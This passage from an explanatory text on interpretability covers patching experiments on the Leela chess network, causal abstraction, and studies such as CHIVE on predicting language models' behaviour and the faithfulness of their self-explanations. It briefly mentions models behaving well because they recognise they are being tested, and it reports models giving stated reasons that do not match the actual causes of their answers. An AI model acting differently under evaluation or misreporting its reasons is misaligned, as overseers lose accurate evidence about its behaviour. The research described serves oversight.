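If the edited position were very different from the original, nearly every patch would have some effect, and the experiment would reveal little about look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues therefore allowed only one edit per position, which could add a pawn, remove a pawn, or move another piece to an empty square. This usually gave a few hundred legal candidates. They kept a candidate only if

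- Leela's probability for the original best move fell below 10 per cent;
- the log odds of that move fell by no more than 0.2 in a much smaller and weaker network; and
- the edit didn't noticeably improve the position for the player to move.

From these they chose the edit that changed the weak network's move probabilities least. With w for those probabilities, D for a measure of the difference between two distributions, and m for the original best move, the main part of the search is

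minimize D(w(e(s)), w(s)) over the permitted edits e, subject to P_Leela(m given e(s)) < 0.1

This is a counterfactual search. The constraint corresponds to validity and the minimized quantity to distance, though here distance is the change in the weak network's output instead of the number of pieces moved. An enemy pawn that attacks g6 would make both networks less likely to choose the knight move. An edit that changes only Leela's output is more likely to affect a calculation that the weak network can't do. The result is used only to supply the activations for the patch, although an edited chess position can also be an explanation for a person to read.

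Jenner and colleagues also used the weak network to choose the puzzles. They started with 900,000 from the chess website Lichess and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved, that were hard for the weak network, and in which Black's reply was easy to predict. In 83 per cent of these, Black's reply landed on the same square as White's first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47 per cent of the original puzzles. The effects were weaker in the remaining puzzles, so the averages don't show how much Leela looks ahead in an ordinary game.

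### Information about a move that nobody has played

In the early layers, patching the edited square had the largest effect, because the two inputs differ only there. In the late layers, the landing square of the first move mattered most, because the network computes the move's score from it. In the middle layers, the landing square of the third move, h4 in the example, was unusually important. Patching it after layer 10 reduced the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average. The largest effect among all the other squares in each puzzle averaged 0.55, enough to lower a move's probability from 50 to 37 per cent.

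The landing square of Black's reply did not stand out. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies may have been too obvious, or that hiding Black's best reply from the network doesn't make White's first move look worse.

Jenner and colleagues then looked for how information gets from h4 to g6. Information passes between squares through attention heads. Each head computes a weight for every pair of squares, which sets how much one square receives from the other. Leela has 360 heads with 4,096 weights each. When they patched the heads one at a time, L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12) had by far the largest average effect. They then zeroed the one weight in this head that sets how much the first move's landing square receives from the third move's. This reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles, while zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller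 effect. In puzzles where Black replied on a different square, however, zeroing the other weights had the larger effect.

Another 22 heads connect squares a knight's move apart, 27 connect squares a bishop's move apart, and 29 connect squares a rook's move apart. If a rook makes the third move, the rook heads could help the network compute what the rook would attack from its new square. To test this, Jenner and colleagues blocked information from leaving that square through the heads for the piece that made the move. They used puzzles that continued beyond the third move, and the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of them. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

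They also trained a probe, a small program that predicts a fact from the activations. It identified the third move's landing square 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for probes trained on a copy of Leela with random weights. Probes can only show that the activations contain this information, so the evidence that Leela uses it comes from the patches.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found weaker signs of the fifth and seventh moves. Cruz also studied 609 puzzles in which Leela split its probability about equally between two good lines of play. Patching the third move's square in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely, which suggests that the network compares lines. But Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't settle whether the network plans or matches sophisticated patterns. The patching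 results are evidence against a pattern that involves only the pieces around the king, but a learned pattern could also include h4.

### Finding the right move and losing it

Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles that Leela solves, but Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined puzzles that the same network gets wrong. For each layer, they cancelled the contributions of all later layers and sent the activations straight to the part of the network that scores moves. This "logit lens" gives the move that the network would choose if its calculation stopped there. In many puzzles, which they call forgotten puzzles, the right move ranked first after some earlier layer but not at the end.

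They found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones with filters modelled on the 2024 study, though they report different cut-offs for the weak network. They then repeated the earlier experiments on the forgotten puzzles. The third move's landing square again stood out, with somewhat smaller effects. Zeroing the same weight in L12H12 again reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles, and probes identified the third move up to 79 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for solved puzzles. In one forgotten checkmate, look-ahead still supported the right move, but not enough for the network to choose it. The move's final probability was 5.8 per cent, which fell to 1.0 per cent without that weight.

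Sandmann and colleagues attribute these failures to a learned preference for safe play. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68 per cent Leela plays a quiet move instead. They measured this preference with formulas for king safety and threats from an older version of the chess program Stockfish, and found that Leela's later layers increasingly favoured moves that these formulas rated as safer. The researchers then added a fixed set of numbers to the activations after layer 13, chosen to make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. With this change, Leela solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had solved before.

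This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the failures, but 71.7 per cent probably overstates how often the network discards a solution it has computed. In the general set, the network with the same change solved 62 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, but also 34 per cent of those it had not originally solved at any layer. The second group had no earlier solution to restore, so part of the gain seems to come from bolder play on puzzles where risky moves work.

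The training objective doesn't explain the failures either. Leela's network learns to imitate the results of a search. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the right move an average of 93 per cent of its visits.

The 2024 result still holds as a causal finding, because information about the third move does raise the probability of the right first move. But it doesn't show that look-ahead decides what Leela plays. The earlier study left out the puzzles in which other influences outweighed look-ahead, and predictions based on look-ahead alone would be wrong for every forgotten puzzle.

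### Testing a simpler causal model

A patch on h4 tests whether the information stored there matters. A stricter test is whether a network's calculation follows a plan that someone has written down. Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a network that takes in three numbers and always returns their sum. One possible plan is

S := a + b

total := S + c

Suppose we think one of the network's activations, L, stores S, the sum of the first two numbers. We run the network on (1, 3, 5), for which S is 4 and the total is 9, and on (4, 5, 6), for which S is 9. In the plan, setting S to 9 during the first calculation gives 9 + 5 = 14. In the network, we copy L from the second run into the first. If the network also returns 14, this is evidence that L stores S. Copying an activation from one input's run into another's is called an interchange intervention.

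The output would be different if L stored something else:

| What L stores | Total after the copy |
|---|---|
| a + b | 14 |
| a | 12 |
| b + c | 12 |
| The complete total | 15 |
| Nothing that the network uses | 9 |

All five networks give correct sums on ordinary inputs, so testing their answers can't tell them apart. One pair of inputs isn't always enough, since a result of 12 fits two rows. Copying from (4, 5, 7) instead would separate them, because the result would be 12 if the copied value is a and 13 if it is b + c.

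*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) defines interchange intervention accuracy, which is calculated over many pairs, as the proportion of interventions that lead to the same output in the plan and the network. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes a network that is always right on ordinary inputs but not under these interventions, so the proposed plan doesn't describe how the network works.

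*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) states the general condition. An alignment assigns a separate group of the network's values to each variable in the plan and translates each group's values into a value of its variable. The plan is a causal abstraction of the network if intervening on the network and then translating the outcome always gives the same result as translating the intervention and then carrying it out in the plan.

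Activation patching is a special case in this theory, but the chess experiments are far from providing a complete abstraction. A causal model of Leela's look-ahead would have to predict which move the network plays after each patch, not only that the knight move becomes less likely. Jenner and colleagues say they have no precise description of how the look-ahead works.

### Values that never occur together

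A patched run combines activations from two positions, possibly in a way that no single position would produce. On Woodward's account, the intervention still shows what the network would do in that state, but it is difficult to draw conclusions about ordinary runs from this.

Suppose a network receives two whole numbers, a and b, and stores their sum and their difference, a − b. For (1, 3) it stores 4 and −2, and for (4, 5) it stores 9 and −1. Copying only the sum from the second run into the first gives 9 and −2, which would require a = 3.5 and b = 5.5. Because no whole-number input produces these values, the network could respond in ways it never normally does. Geiger and colleagues describe how to avoid this by translating the stored values back into a and b, exchanging only a, and converting the result back into a sum and difference. That gives a = 4 and b = 3, stored as 7 and 1, which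 an ordinary input can produce. This method requires knowing or learning the right translation.

The chess experiments can be defended in three ways. First, Stanford AI Lab notes that an interchange intervention uses values from another actual input, whereas other methods insert zeros or noise. Second, the edited positions differ from the originals by only one small change, so the mixture of activations should stay close to normal. Third, if any unnatural mixture disrupted the network, patching other squares should have done similar damage. This third defense is weaker than it looks, because the two runs may hardly differ on those squares, in which case patching them changes little.

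The objection applies more strongly to the change that made Leela bolder. Taken together, the added numbers were half as large as the usual activations at that layer, and they did not come from a real position. The best defence is that random additions, tested the same way, improved the results much less.

### Causes with a backup

A patch can also have no effect on the output even though the network uses the information, because another component supplies it too. The loan refused on two grounds had the same structure. Sandmann and colleagues found such a backup in Leela. They took 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which the right move still ranked first after the second-last layer and patching showed signs of look-ahead. They zeroed the weight between the two landing squares first in head L12H12 alone, then in both L12H12 and L13H3.

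| Weights set to zero | Right move loses first place |
|---|---|
| The weight between the landing squares in L12H12 | 29.9% |
| All the other weights in L12H12 | 9.8% |
| The weight between the landing squares in both heads | 44.4% |
| The largest other weight in each head | 7.5% |

Testing L12H12 alone therefore understates how often the top-ranked move depends on look-ahead. Even 44.4 per cent is a lower bound, because the information may also travel by other routes.

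Testing components together can show whether one makes up for another, but Leela's 360 attention heads form 64,620 pairs and more than seven million sets of three. It is often easier to intervene before the routes divide. Patching the activation at h4 after layer 10 changes what both heads later receive from that square, so neither can make up for the other.

Cruz found that probes could partly identify the opponent's replies from Leela's activations, but patching the activations at the squares of those replies had no significant direct effect. Leela may not use that information, or several components may carry it, so that replacing one makes little difference.

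## Testing an explanation by the changes it predicts

The plan for the adding network was testable because it implied what the network would return after each copy. An explanation in ordinary words is similarly testable if it implies what the model would do with other inputs.

Counterfactual simulatability is how much an explanation helps someone predict what a model does on changed inputs. The true cause of a language model's answer is usually unknown, so an explanation can't be compared with it directly. But anyone who can run the model can change the input and check a prediction based on the explanation. A correct prediction doesn't show how the model works inside, because models can behave the same way for different reasons, as the two chess programs did when they sacrificed the same knight.

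### Scoring an explanation

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) applied this test to language models' free-text explanations. Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. The table lists five more questions, with hypothetical answers from the model.

| Question | Answer that the explanation implies | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
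| Can sparrows fly? | Yes | Yes |
| Can parrots fly? | Yes | Yes |
| Can penguins fly? | Yes | No |
| Can ostriches fly? | Yes | Yes |
| Can salmon fly? | None | No |

The explanation implies nothing about salmon, so that question doesn't count. Chen and colleagues define precision as the share of the remaining questions on which the model gives the implied answer, here 3/4. The model's false answer about ostriches counts in the explanation's favour because precision measures how well the explanation predicts the model's answers, whether or not they are true. A second measure, generality, is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of questions that the explanation covers. An explanation that applied only to eagles might be perfectly precise but would help with very few questions.

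Precision doesn't show how much the reader gained from the explanation. Someone who assumed that the model answered correctly about birds would have predicted "no" for penguins and ostriches and also been right on three of the four questions. Later studies therefore compare readers' predictions with and without the explanation.

On yes-or-no general-knowledge questions, GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 81 to 84 per cent, and the older GPT-3.5's had a precision of about 77 per cent. In one case, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people there rarely eat pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 answered "no" when asked whether it is.

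### CHIVE's experiments on real conversations

Chen and colleagues had language models invent the follow-up questions. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, instead look for odd behaviour in real conversations and investigate what causes it. Their program, CHIVE, which they published in August 2026, works in four steps:

1. It collects 30 responses from the model under study to each prompt. Most prompts come from people's conversations with chatbots.
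2. Another language model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30 per cent of them. It writes a yes-or-no question that defines the behaviour, and this question then stays fixed.
3. An investigator, also a language model, makes 5 to 15 edits to the prompt. After each edit, the program collects another 30 responses, and a separate model answers the fixed question for each one.
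4. A judge scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation, from 1 to 10. The evaluation keeps investigations that score at least 8.

One investigation examined an error that Google's Gemma-3-27B made about a function called randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min. randomNum(10, 2) therefore returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, for example as 2 to 9. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", only 1 response in 30 contained the error. The error rate was 57 per cent with the names "upper" and "lower", and 93 per cent when the function appeared without the surrounding code. The parameter names, not the surrounding code, therefore caused most of the errors.

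Karvonen and colleagues judge whether a prediction is correct only by the measured effects of the edits. They don't treat the investigator's written explanations as correct, because many probably miss some causes or get them wrong.

### Predicting with access to activations

To test predictors, Karvonen and colleagues turn the experiments into claims that an edit would change the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points. The false claims are hard to recognise as false because they come from edits that looked promising enough to test.

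A predictor, again a language model, reads the conversation and estimates the probability that the claim is true. Some predictors could also make up to five calls to one of three tools that read the activations of the model under study:

- An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in words.
- A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into a small number of labelled features.

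The score, called AUROC, is the probability that a predictor rates a random true claim above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows the scores on 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B.

| What the predictor had | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Activation oracle as well | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
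| Natural-language autoencoder as well | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Sparse autoencoder as well | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool raised any predictor's score, and two lowered Gemini's considerably. Changing the number of tool calls, or how much text each call covered, made no clear difference for Opus 4.8. The tools didn't help with a second model, Qwen3-8B, either.

The tools' outputs usually described both the edited feature and the behaviour, but the predictor could already see these in the conversation. It needed the link between them. A language-model judge found that the natural-language autoencoder had stated that link for only 3 of 479 true claims.

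Some of the autoencoder's descriptions were misleading. In one conversation about Twitch, a video-streaming site, Gemma filled in "xqc" as the channel, though the user had named none. The name belongs to a famous streamer, but it also appeared in the prompt as a default setting for an unrelated tool, and changing that default removed the behaviour. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and when the predictor was given them, its probability for the true claim fell from 0.56 to 0.32.

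The result covers three tools that only read activations. Karvonen and colleagues excluded activation patching and other interventions because a predictor that could intervene would come close to running the experiment instead of predicting its result. They also don't know how high a score is possible, since some effects may be unpredictable until someone makes the edit.

They acknowledge that the test is only a proxy for the tools' real uses. Anyone who can run the model can make the edit and see the result, so nobody needs a tool to predict it. Developers use such tools mainly where no clean edit exists, for example to find out whether a model behaved well because it recognized that it was being tested. In a post on Anthropic's alignment blog, Karvonen and colleagues note that Anthropic uses similar tools in its own safety reports, often to support claims about what a model believed. CHIVE's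 behaviours are also simpler than many in those reports. They call the tools' failure on simple, checkable causes discouraging for harder cases, and recommend treating causal claims based on the tools as suggestive evidence only.

### Models trained to predict their own changes

CHIVE's claims can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 examples and Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000, each to predict whether an edit would change its own behaviour. On investigations left out of the training data, both models had an AUROC within 0.03 of that of Opus 4.8, which read the same conversations.

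A further test used prompts with a planted cue, a type of prompt the training had not targeted. In some, a user asked who was at fault in a dispute and added their own opinion. In others, an exam question came with a hint, such as the answer a professor supposedly favoured. Each model was given its own reply and asked whether removing the cue would change its answer. The correct response was "yes" in half of the cases, so guessing would give 50 per cent. The table shows accuracies calculated from the reported rates of correct and false "yes" answers.

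| Model under study | Cue | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | User's opinion | 50% | 86.5% | 77.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Exam hint | 50% | 65% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | User's opinion | 50% | 55.5% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Exam hint | 59% | 72% | 79.5% |

Training helped in all four cases, though only one result beat Opus 4.8. The larger model still answered "yes" far too rarely, doing so in only 11 per cent of the cases where the user's opinion had changed its answer.

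Karvonen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on claims about each other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as accurately as the other predicted its own, so the training probably taught them patterns that another model could learn too. The gains from training therefore don't show that the models learned to inspect their own workings.

### Asking a model for its own counterfactual

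A user can also ask a language model what change to the input would have led it to give a different answer. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) tested such self-generated counterfactuals, among other explanations, and found that their accuracy depended heavily on the model and the dataset. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) also required the change to be as small as possible.

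Mayne and colleagues used three prediction tasks with two to four features each. In the simplest, a model judges from a person's age and education whether they earn more than 50,000 dollars. With 80 ages and 24 levels of education, there are only 1,920 combinations. The researchers asked the model about every one, so they knew where its answers differed and the smallest change to each person's features that would alter the answer. They then asked the model for a counterfactual and checked it in a fresh conversation, where the model couldn't see its earlier answer.

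Without further instructions, the seven models nearly always gave valid counterfactuals, but the changes were much too large. OpenAI's o3 gave valid counterfactuals 100 per cent of the time on all three tasks. But when it had to change a house so that its predicted price would exceed 1.5 million dollars, 46 per cent of its answers were the largest house in the data, with the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors.

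When Mayne and colleagues asked for the smallest change that would work, average validity on the income task fell from 97.14 to 36.30 per cent. Most of the proposed changes were too small to cross the decision boundary, though those that did cross it were close to the minimum. Across all models and tasks, the share of answers that named a nearest counterfactual rose only from 2.9 to 14.9 per cent. Without the request for the smallest change, a typical answer was like telling the loan applicant with 25,000 dollars in the bank that a balance of a million would be enough, which is true but uninformative. With the request, it was like suggesting a balance of 27,000, which would lead to another refusal.

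Several simple explanations for these failures don't hold up:

- The boundary was not too unstable to find. Mayne and colleagues reworded the income question 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, and 91.4 per cent of its failed counterfactuals failed with every wording.
- The stronger models could measure distance. In a separate test, o3 always picked the nearest of four candidates.
- Telling a model to predict its own answers before responding hardly helped. It raised the validity of one reasoning model's minimal counterfactuals from 21.4 to 23.3 per cent.

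Mayne and colleagues read 30 reasoning traces and found that the model never tried to predict its own answer and often wrote as if another model had made the prediction. They point out that ordinary training doesn't reward models for predicting what they would answer in another conversation. CHIVE's results suggest that training models to make such predictions can help, but the models in the 2025 study had not received this training, and newer models may do better. A user who can query the model repeatedly can more safely use a nearest-input search, which checks each candidate by running the model.

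### Explanations in a model's own words

Most explanations from language models name a reason without proposing a specific change. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that these explanations help other models predict the first model's behaviour, raising accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. On CHIVE's claims, ordinary self-explanations did not help. Karvonen and colleagues suggest the results differ because the tasks did: the positive study used classification of structured records, while theirs used unusual behaviour in open-ended conversations. When they trained models to write explanations like the investigator's, these explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

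A single edit can cast doubt on a model's stated reason. Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first on the list, and its reasoning mentioned that the show had been a big hit. When the investigator moved the show to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

#### Explaining a chess move

In chess, researchers can check whether an explanation fits a particular decision. In *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (September 2026), Parfenova had language models choose and explain moves in 200 endgame puzzles. She then removed explicit mentions of moves from the explanations and asked a second model, the decoder, to work out which move the first had chosen.

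When GPT-4.1-mini decoded its own explanations, it recovered its moves 38 to 40 per cent of the time. Two other decoders managed only 6 to 10 per cent. To find out how much the explanation contributed, Parfenova varied what these two decoders received for 50 of the puzzles:

| What the decoder saw | Moves recovered, Llama-3.3-70B | Moves recovered, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| The board | 4.7% | 0.7% |
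| The board and the explanation without its moves | 7.3% | 2.0% |
| The board and an explanation from another puzzle | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| The board and the full explanation | 68.0% | 73.7% |

The full explanations made the move easy to recover mostly because they named it. When the explanations didn't include the moves, the gain over seeing the board alone was small enough to be due to chance. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by testing explanations on other inputs, where knowing the original answer isn't enough.

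The wording could still influence a model's choice. When Parfenova gave Qwen2.5-32B an explanation from another puzzle, the correct move dropped out of its top three more often, by 16 to 18 percentage points for two of the three styles of explanation.

She also altered 25 puzzles by shifting a king or pawn and ran a small model, Mistral-7B, on the new positions. The model chose a different move in 96 per cent of them, and the wording of its explanations usually changed too. It was therefore not simply repeating its first answer, but this is weak evidence that it understood the change, because a program choosing at random among 20 legal moves would pick a different one about 95 per cent of the time. The alterations could also change which move was best, so a different move might be right or wrong.

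The same test can't show whether the explanations became more or less informative, because the decoder recovered the move so rarely that its success rate had almost no room to fall. The test also didn't measure whether the explanation of the first position helped to predict the move in the second, which counterfactual simulatability requires. The models were also poor players, and stronger ones might give more informative explanations. GPT-4.1-mini solved fewer than 10 per cent of the puzzles and made a legal move in only about half.

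### What people can predict

Researchers developed many counterfactual methods before they knew whether the explanations helped anyone. Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021) surveyed 100 methods in *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* and found that only 21 per cent had been tested with users.

Later studies show that people's approval is not enough to test an explanation. Chen and colleagues asked people to rate how plausible the models' explanations were, based on their logic and factual accuracy. The raters agreed moderately with each other (0.388), but their ratings had almost no correlation with precision (0.012). Training a model to produce explanations that people approve of may therefore not make its behaviour easier to predict.

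In one of the Atari studies, better understanding did not make participants more satisfied. Participants in the Alien Zoo played better, but their understanding did not improve.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested whether a model's explanations help people predict its answers. They took 50 general-knowledge questions and changed each in seven ways. Participants saw the answer GPT-4, described to them as a "robot", gave to the original question, with or without its explanation. They then predicted its answer to a changed version, under instructions to predict the robot's answer instead of giving their own. The explanations improved people's predictions.

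They also helped language models do the same task, raising a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15. These models could abstain when what they had seen didn't support an answer, so part of the gain may come from answering more often.

The gain also depended on how Hong and Roth changed the question. When they added relevant facts to it, the stronger model predicted 63 per cent of the answers without an explanation, which left less room for improvement. An explanation can therefore look useful or useless depending on which changes the researchers choose.
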